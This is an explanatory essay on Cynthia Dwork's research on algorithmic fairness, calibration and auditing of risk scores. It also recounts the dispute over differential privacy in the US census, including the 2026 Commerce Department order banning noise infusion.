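Oracle access lets the board query the program about any patient, including one outside the sample. For example, the board might submit a real patient's file with one entry changed. George reports that Dwork said in her Northeastern lecture that an auditor with this access could potentially build a discrimination case. Oracle access adds power because the board can choose its questions after seeing the patient. Dwork and colleagues prove that a board that asks all its questions before seeing the patient, and keeps only a short summary of the answers, can detect no more than an equally complex set of tests with sample access.

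They use an artificial problem about networks to prove that oracle access can be much stronger. In simplified form, suppose the right score depends on how many groups of five people in a network all know each other. Counting these groups in a large network takes the auditor too long. But for each person, she can use the program to count the groups of four among that person's acquaintances who all know each other. She then adds up the counts and divides by five, because each group of five has been counted once for each member. She is using the program's results on easier problems to check its result on a harder one.

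The fourth level, code access, gives the board the program itself. The board can run it to do everything described above, and can also analyze how it works.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores should at least be able to query the algorithm, not just see a list of its past predictions. They present this as the first scientific support for what had been a political argument, and mention American courts as a place where it matters. The proof supports the principle, but it can't show how much more an auditor would learn about an actual bail algorithm, because the outcomes in the proof come from a counting problem chosen to be hard. Query access also has the practical advantage that a company can answer an auditor's questions without publishing its code, which addresses part of the dispute over secret algorithms at the 2017 Harvard panel.

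Stricter audits also make the algorithm harder to build. At the first two levels, a program that passes need only be moderately larger than the tests. With oracle access it may have to be enormously larger, and if counting groups in networks is as hard as computer scientists believe, in some cases no efficient program can pass. A regulator who required indistinguishability at this level for every tool could be asking for something impossible.

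### Passing without being true

In the world without uncertainty, a score of 0.75 is wrong for all 1,000 people, but it still passes every test that can't separate the 750 from the 250. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their results show "the ability to learn an *incorrect* model" that efficient inspection can't detect. So a company whose scores pass can justifiably say that a particular set of tests found no difference between its predictions and reality, but not that your score is your chance of the outcome.

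The result can also change when the data change. Suppose a hospital introduces a blood test that separates the two kinds of patient. The old scores now fail, although neither the patients nor the program has changed. Dwork and colleagues see this as a path to progress, since the hospital can use the new information to correct the old scores. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but the correction comes too late for a patient already refused treatment because of the old score.

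Even measuring how far a score is from calibrated is difficult. The most popular measure, expected calibration error, takes the gap between each score and the actual rate among the people who received it, and averages the gaps over everybody. In the world without uncertainty, giving everyone 0.75 has an error of 0. If the 750 instead receive 0.7501 and the 250 receive 0.7499, everybody with the higher score has the outcome and nobody with the lower one does, so the error jumps to about 0.375. Gopalan and Hu list four things a good measure should do, including staying stable under such tiny changes, and report that no known measure does all four. An auditor therefore has to specify how she measures calibration, as well as which groups she checks.

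Mathematicians have since found many uses for these definitions. *Defensive Generation* (2026) builds on a 2025 paper by Dwork and others and extends outcome indistinguishability beyond yes-or-no outcomes. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) uses calibration and a weaker relative of multicalibration to prove a result about which problems are hard for computers. The abstract for a Toronto seminar by Dwork, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Prediction, fairness, and... complexity theory?*, had advertised contributions to deep learning and complexity "even when fairness is not a concern". These uses are good evidence that the definitions are fruitful, but they don't show whether a court or an employer should rely on a score.

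### Why "fair" needs a definition attached

A score can be calibrated in every group and still look unfair. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Julia Angwin and her colleagues reported that it more often mislabeled Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Other researchers replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

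Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that both sides could be right. They considered three requirements: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't have it. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the outcome is equally common in the two groups.

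Suppose a tool gives every defendant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and is calibrated in both groups. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants receive the higher score, and in group B, 20 of 100 do. Then 50 people in group A are arrested again (40 with the higher score and 10 with the lower), compared with 32 in group B (16 and 16). Among those who are not arrested again, the average score is 0.32 in group A and about 0.24 in group B. The tool therefore rates these people as more dangerous on average if they belong to group A, although a score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups.

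The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Call that number k, out of N people, and let y be the average score of those who have the outcome and x the average score of those who don't. Then

yk + x(N − k) = k, and so x(N − k) = k(1 − y)

If the prediction isn't perfect, y is less than 1, and k/(N − k) equals x/(1 − y). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same ratio of people with the outcome to people without it. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that relaxing the requirements slightly doesn't help much, and they stress that the conflict applies equally to scores that people assign.

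A vendor who calls a tool "fair" without saying which requirement it meets has told a court very little, because the tool will almost always violate another reasonable requirement. Outcome indistinguishability is subject to the same conflict, and it favors calibration. Dwork and colleagues defend this choice by distinguishing properties that reality always has from properties it may lack. The true probabilities are always calibrated, but if the future is uncertain and the outcome is more common in one group, they violate at least one of the other two requirements. This is a good reason to want calibrated predictions, but a weaker reason to be satisfied with calibration in a bail decision, where one might object to the reality that the predictions reflect.

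### Predicting for a better world

In the Northeastern lecture, Dwork objected to people who produce a sexist scoring function and say it is the best they can do with the data they have. "Then don't produce the scoring function," she said. In her view, they should say that they need different kinds of data.

Different data is sometimes enough, but often the problem is in the outcomes. In *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023) give the example of a talented woman whose chances at a news organization depend partly on whether it is supportive of women or hostile to them. If a hostile organization scores her chances accurately, the score will be low, and it will pass an audit because the hostility does reduce her chances. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum propose predicting instead how likely she would be to succeed in a better world. Someone specifies a correction,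 a rule that converts people's real chances into the chances they would have in that world. This is difficult because the computer has no outcomes from the better world to learn from and no access to the real chances either.

The two worlds from the Ding Shum lecture show why an algorithm may be unable to learn the corrected scores. Suppose the correction adds 0.2 to the chance of success of each of the 1,000 people, up to a maximum of 1. In the uncertain world, everyone goes from 0.75 to 0.95, so about 950 people should succeed in the better world. In the world without uncertainty, the 750 people who were certain to succeed stay at 1 and the other 250 go from 0 to 0.2, so about 800 should succeed. The data can't show which world is the real one, so no algorithm can learn the scores for this correction.

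Other corrections avoid the problem. Suppose that 90% of another group succeeds, and that the correction is meant to bring these 1,000 people up to the same rate. It can do so by turning each failure into a success with probability 0.6. In the uncertain world, everyone's chance becomes 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.9. In the other world, 750 people stay at 1 and 250 go from 0 to 0.6, so the average is also 0.9. Dwork and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn multicalibrated scores for the better world exactly when the correction has the same average effect whether or not the future is uncertain.

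The theorem applies only after somebody has chosen the correction. A correction that closed half of the gap between the two groups would be just as easy to learn, and would lead an employer to hire different people. Somebody therefore has to decide what the better world looks like, just as somebody had to decide who counts as alike for the similarity metric. The employer also still operates in this world. If the news organization hires the woman because of her corrected score but remains hostile, she may well fail, and her failure will go into the data for the next algorithm.

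Dwork has tried to bring this work closer to practice in hiring. In 2023 she founded the Hire Aspirations Institute at Harvard, which studies online hiring platforms, "from data and algorithms to corrective transformations and the law". It brings computer scientists together with specialists in law, economics, critical race theory and organizational behavior, whose expertise is more useful than a theorem for debating which correction an employer should use. The institute's news page lists press coverage from June 2023 and January 2024, but no research findings.

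## Trust, regulation and the census dispute, 2021 to 2026

A theorem about a lending algorithm is of little use to someone the algorithm has refused a loan. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an essay by Dwork and the Harvard law professor Martha Minow in the journal Daedalus, considers why people distrust such systems and what might help.

Dwork and Minow borrow an account of trust from the political theorist Russell Hardin. You trust someone when you have reason to think they count your interests among their own, for instance because they want the relationship to continue. Technology companies often give people reason to think the opposite. Airbnb bought a firm with a patented "trait analyzer" that searches blogs and social networks to score people for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Airbnb says it isn't using the software, but Dwork and Minow think the purchase alone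 was cause for concern. A good track record can't fully reassure people either, because nobody can check a one-off prediction against a true probability.

Courts earn trust partly by giving the people affected a voice, but defendants, parents and social media users have almost no say in the algorithms that score them. Dwork and Minow admit that giving them a say can reduce trust. In one experiment, people who could give feedback to an algorithmic system came to trust it less, perhaps because they saw how inaccurate it was, which would justify their loss of trust.

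Publishing the algorithm doesn't help much, because machine learning combines data into features that almost never mean anything to people. Even an expert auditor who sees these features may be unable to explain a decision. Dwork and Minow also warn that disclosure can contribute to misunderstandings when people are already distrustful.

They want the people affected to help decide what an algorithm is for, which data it learns from and how its makers judge it. They also want independent experts to audit it and regulators to make companies consider more than their own interests. They cite the X-ray as a precedent, since the public distrusted it until regulation, professional training and health standards made it acceptable. They argue that people also need a way to challenge mistakes, and that companies should invest in this in proportion to the harm their mistakes can do. They say that designers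 who reply that this would cost too much at their scale are "scaling irresponsibly".

All of these remedies can be used before fairness is fully defined. For example, a court can correct a risk score that was based on another man's criminal record. But if the record is accurate and the defendant objects that his score should be 0.5 instead of 0.7, the reviewer needs a standard for what would make the score wrong. The essay doesn't supply one, so complaints like his still require a definition of fairness.

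Dwork repeated the point about scale when she accepted an award on 1 May 2026. Her host, the Michael Dukakis Institute, paraphrased her in *Professor Cynthia Dwork’s Acceptance Remarks* as saying that society must choose whether to scale AI responsibly or irresponsibly, and that the choice is a matter for governance, regulation and democracy. Five weeks later, the US government banned the use of her best-known definition in its main economic and population statistics.

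### An attack on the bureau's own tables

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed statistics, but the law forbids it from revealing what any particular person reported. By 2016 the bureau had reason to doubt that it was meeting both requirements. It had published billions of statistics about the 308 million people in the 2010 census, and Dwork told Angwin that this put it in the "too many overly accurate" category.

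The bureau therefore tried a reconstruction attack on its own tables, using a computer to search for records that fit all of them. Angwin reports that the bureau reconstructed the location, sex, age and ethnicity of 46% of the population, or about 140 million people. It then matched these records with commercial databases and re-identified more than 52 million people, about one in six of the population.

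In July 2026, Dwork gave further figures in a reply to readers of *An American privacy emergency*, her guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog. She wrote that a reconstruction attack on the 2010 census had used only 5 billion of about 150 billion published statistics. It could infer, with 95% accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common answer in their census block, the smallest area for which the bureau publishes counts. These people matter because an attacker who assumed the most common answer for everyone on a block would be wrong about all of them.

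She was responding partly to a reader who called reconstruction "a very weird threat model". He argued that anyone with the databases needed to put names to the records probably already knows people's ethnicity or can infer it better without the census. Dwork's figures are strong evidence that the tables leaked information, but they don't show that a data broker couldn't have found it elsewhere. Still, the bureau's legal duty concerns what it publishes, regardless of what data can be bought elsewhere.

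### Noise and post-processing

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census during a fight over immigration. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* recounts that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced in March 2018 that the census would ask about citizenship, and that the Supreme Court disallowed the question in June 2019. John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, says in Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* that the planned question made the bureau determined to strengthen its protections.

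The bureau's algorithm, TopDown, first adds noise to the counts. Some of the resulting "noisy measurements" are negative, so a second step, called post-processing, converts them into tables without negative numbers. The bureau added no noise to the state population totals, which determine seats in Congress.

Dwork objected to the post-processing. Suppose 100 blocks have no members of some group, and the noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. About 50 blocks will show 1 and about 50 will show −1, so the total will be close to the true value of 0. If the bureau turns every −1 into 0, the total rises to about 50. Because the state's population is fixed, other counts have to shrink to compensate. Dwork told Angwin that most of TopDown's error came from this step, and that she wished the bureau would either drop it or also release the noisy counts.

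*Denoising the US Census* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) supports her. It replaced the bureau's post-processing with an algorithm called BlueDown, which reduced the error in county-level counts by race by 21% to 36% on 2020 census data without weakening confidentiality. At least that much of the error could therefore have been avoided without changing the noise.

In 2021, though, data users were judging the whole system, and many feared its results would be unusable. States and civil rights groups argued that it damaged the quality of the census and hurt minority groups most. The concern about minority groups was reasonable, because noise distorts small counts most. Alabama sued to stop the system.

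Small counts can also look implausible. Another reader of Aaronson's blog pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic community in New York where the 2020 census reports 17 Native Americans. He doubted that they exist and complained that the public can't tell whether noise produced the number. Dwork replied to a different complaint, that noise had put people in places where nobody can live. She said the bureau added no noise to its counts of places where people can live, so any residents shown in the middle of a lake are the result of a mapping error.

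The reader suggested a rule that a true zero must stay zero. This would make the tables more believable, but it would break differential privacy for every ε, as does the lottery that publishes a few people's full records. If you are the only Native American in a village, a positive count would prove that someone like you is there. Keeping the guarantee therefore means accepting some implausible small counts.

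In July 2021, Dwork, the election lawyer Ruth Greenwood and the political scientist Gary King proposed a compromise. In *There's a simple solution to the latest census fight* (2021), published in the Boston Globe, they asked the bureau to release the noisy measurements as well as the adjusted tables, so that analysts could correct for bias and calculate accurate margins of error. Analysts could not do this for the 1990 to 2010 censuses because the bureau had used swapping, which exchanges details between records, and had kept its workings secret. Dwork and colleagues wrote that "users were made to believe no biases existed".

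Their proposal would help someone who combines hundreds of blocks into a voting district much more than someone who cares about one village. But districts were the immediate concern, and the worst fears about them proved wrong. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Alabama eventually dropped its case and that mapmakers across the country used the noisy data.

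### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department banned two agencies it oversees, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from adding noise to any statistical product. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, makes "coarsening" the preferred protection, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. The bureaus may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban extends well beyond differential privacy, since the Census Bureau also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise.

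The department gives accuracy as its reason for the order. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the order "a positive shift". A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its products, but did not respond when asked for examples. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been "poised" to adopt noise itself, but now uses grouping and rounding, which it says lets it publish more data.

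Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters also find these methods more transparent and easier to understand. Readers can see that "20 to 29" is a range, but they can't tell a noisy 17 from a true 17.

Other supporters have different aims. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, complained in August 2025 that under differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", even if the census asks about citizenship. But the law requires the Census Bureau to prevent individuals from being identified. The think tank also argued that counting noncitizens gives Democratic areas more political power. That is an argument about whom to count, and the noise did not alter the totals used to allocate seats.

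The order defines noise, coarsening and suppression, but not accuracy. For a single count, noise with a privacy loss of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, while rounding to the nearest ten can change the count by up to 5. The order favors the rounded figure, although it may well be further from the true count. Defending that preference requires a definition of "accurate", which Dwork has asked for throughout her career.

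### Two breweries and two bottlers

Dwork published her reply to the order in July with six co-authors, including Abowd and Adam Smith, a co-inventor of differential privacy. They argue that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. They extend an example by the economist Nathan Goldschlag about breweries in a small county to show how coarsening can fail.

If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery workers reveals that firm's size. If it has two, each owner can subtract her own staff from the total to learn her competitor's. The bureau could group the firms into broader categories. To examine this option, Dwork and her co-authors imagine a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned.

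Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firms employ these people:

| | Brewery | Bottler | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| County total | 50 | 20 | 70 |

The bureau publishes employment totals for the two towns, 42 and 28, and county totals for brewing and bottling, 50 and 20. Each total combines two firms. From these totals, an outsider can work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 22 and 42 employees. The bureau then publishes one more harmless-looking figure, the total for publicly owned firms, which is 38.

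Add the brewing total to the publicly owned total. This counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtract the South Bend total, and only the North Bend brewery is left, counted twice:

(50 + 38 − 28) / 2 = 30

Subtraction then gives the figures for the other three firms. Each total was coarse enough to hide the individual firms' figures, but together the totals revealed them all. If the bureau had added noise and published 53, 39 and 27 instead, the same calculation would give 32.5, and an outsider couldn't tell how far that was from the true figure.

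The example is convincing about grouping, but the order also allows rounding. If the bureau rounds the totals to the nearest ten, an outsider can conclude from these three only that the brewery has between 23 and 37 employees. This gives some protection, but it weakens as the bureau publishes more tables, because Dinur and Nissim's attack works whether the errors come from noise or from rounding. The bureau doesn't publish a total for every possible group, but rounding, unlike differential privacy, gives it no general rule for working out how many totals are too many.

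### What has happened since

The order's first visible effect came on 4 August 2026, when the bureau announced that it was indefinitely postponing its 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, a large survey that communities use for planning. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for the delay in a letter to the commerce secretary on 4 September. The signers included the American Statistical Association and the National Association of Home Builders. State governments also depend on these data, and the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) complained that the order had left most decisions about how to apply it for later.

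Some products may shrink drastically. Lars Vilhuber, an economist who helped create the bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, told Talking Points Memo that his team had once simulated withholding sensitive figures instead of adding noise, and found that only about 10% of the data would have remained.

The bureau plans to move the American Community Survey fully to the new methods by 2029. It will release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comment. Abowd expects most political mapmakers to find the coarsened data unusable. A new president could still revoke the order before the 2030 census.

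The related lawsuit has moved away from differential privacy. America First Legal, a group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued in September 2025 to force the release of new 2020 results without the noise. Judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because it came too late, and dismissed a new complaint on 7 July because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice treats the appeal as a dispute about imputation, the bureau's way of estimating people it couldn't reach, and asks the Court to uphold the dismissal.

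On 1 October 2026, Dwork joined Greenwood, danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy on a panel about the census at Harvard Law School. The moderator, Molly Hardy, said in her introduction that the White House budget office was also reviewing disputed plans to add a citizenship question, classify noncitizens as nonresidents and roll back standards for data on race and ethnicity (Hardy, 2026, *Counted*).

### Precision without trust

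In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), two of Dwork's fellow panelists, boyd and Sarathy, had already written about why the 2020 system met such resistance. They argue that the change left people unable to evaluate the quality of the data, and that it weakened trust in the data and the bureau by exposing the "statistical illusions" in census figures.

Census counts had never been exact, but while the bureau kept its swapping method secret, most users could treat them as if they were. Differential privacy allowed the bureau to explain its method and the error it added, which made the new figures look worse than the old ones. By Dwork's standards this was progress, because outsiders could check the bureau's work. But the disclosure also fed misunderstanding, as she and Minow had warned disclosure could, and five years later the department could cite lost confidence as a reason for the ban.

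People also had to make policy choices that the mathematics didn't settle, including the value of ε, which totals would stay exact, and whether avoiding negative numbers in the tables was worth the bias. The Data Foundation warns that "a policy choice can hide inside technical work", and the post-processing is a good example. It favored people who wanted sensible-looking tables over people who needed unbiased totals, though most users saw it as tidying up.

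None of this is an argument for the ban. In *Today's Census News is a Big Deal* (2026), boyd predicts that the ban will mean less data, worse data, less privacy or some mix of these, and Sarathy signed Dwork's post. Critics of the order can also use the definition to compare the privacy and error of different methods, rather than relying on assurances.

Dwork told Aaronson's readers that the post was about political officials bypassing the established procedures for such decisions, not about any single technique. She and her co-authors want professional statisticians to inform the choice of method, and object to "political operatives" making it alone. This fits awkwardly with her view that the choice of ε is a social question, and with the remark, attributed to her in May, that decisions about scaling AI belong to democracy. An elected government may reasonably accept less privacy for more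 accuracy, within the law, but it could have done so by raising ε after a public debate about how much risk people should bear. The department instead banned the method that uses ε, and did not adopt another measure of privacy.
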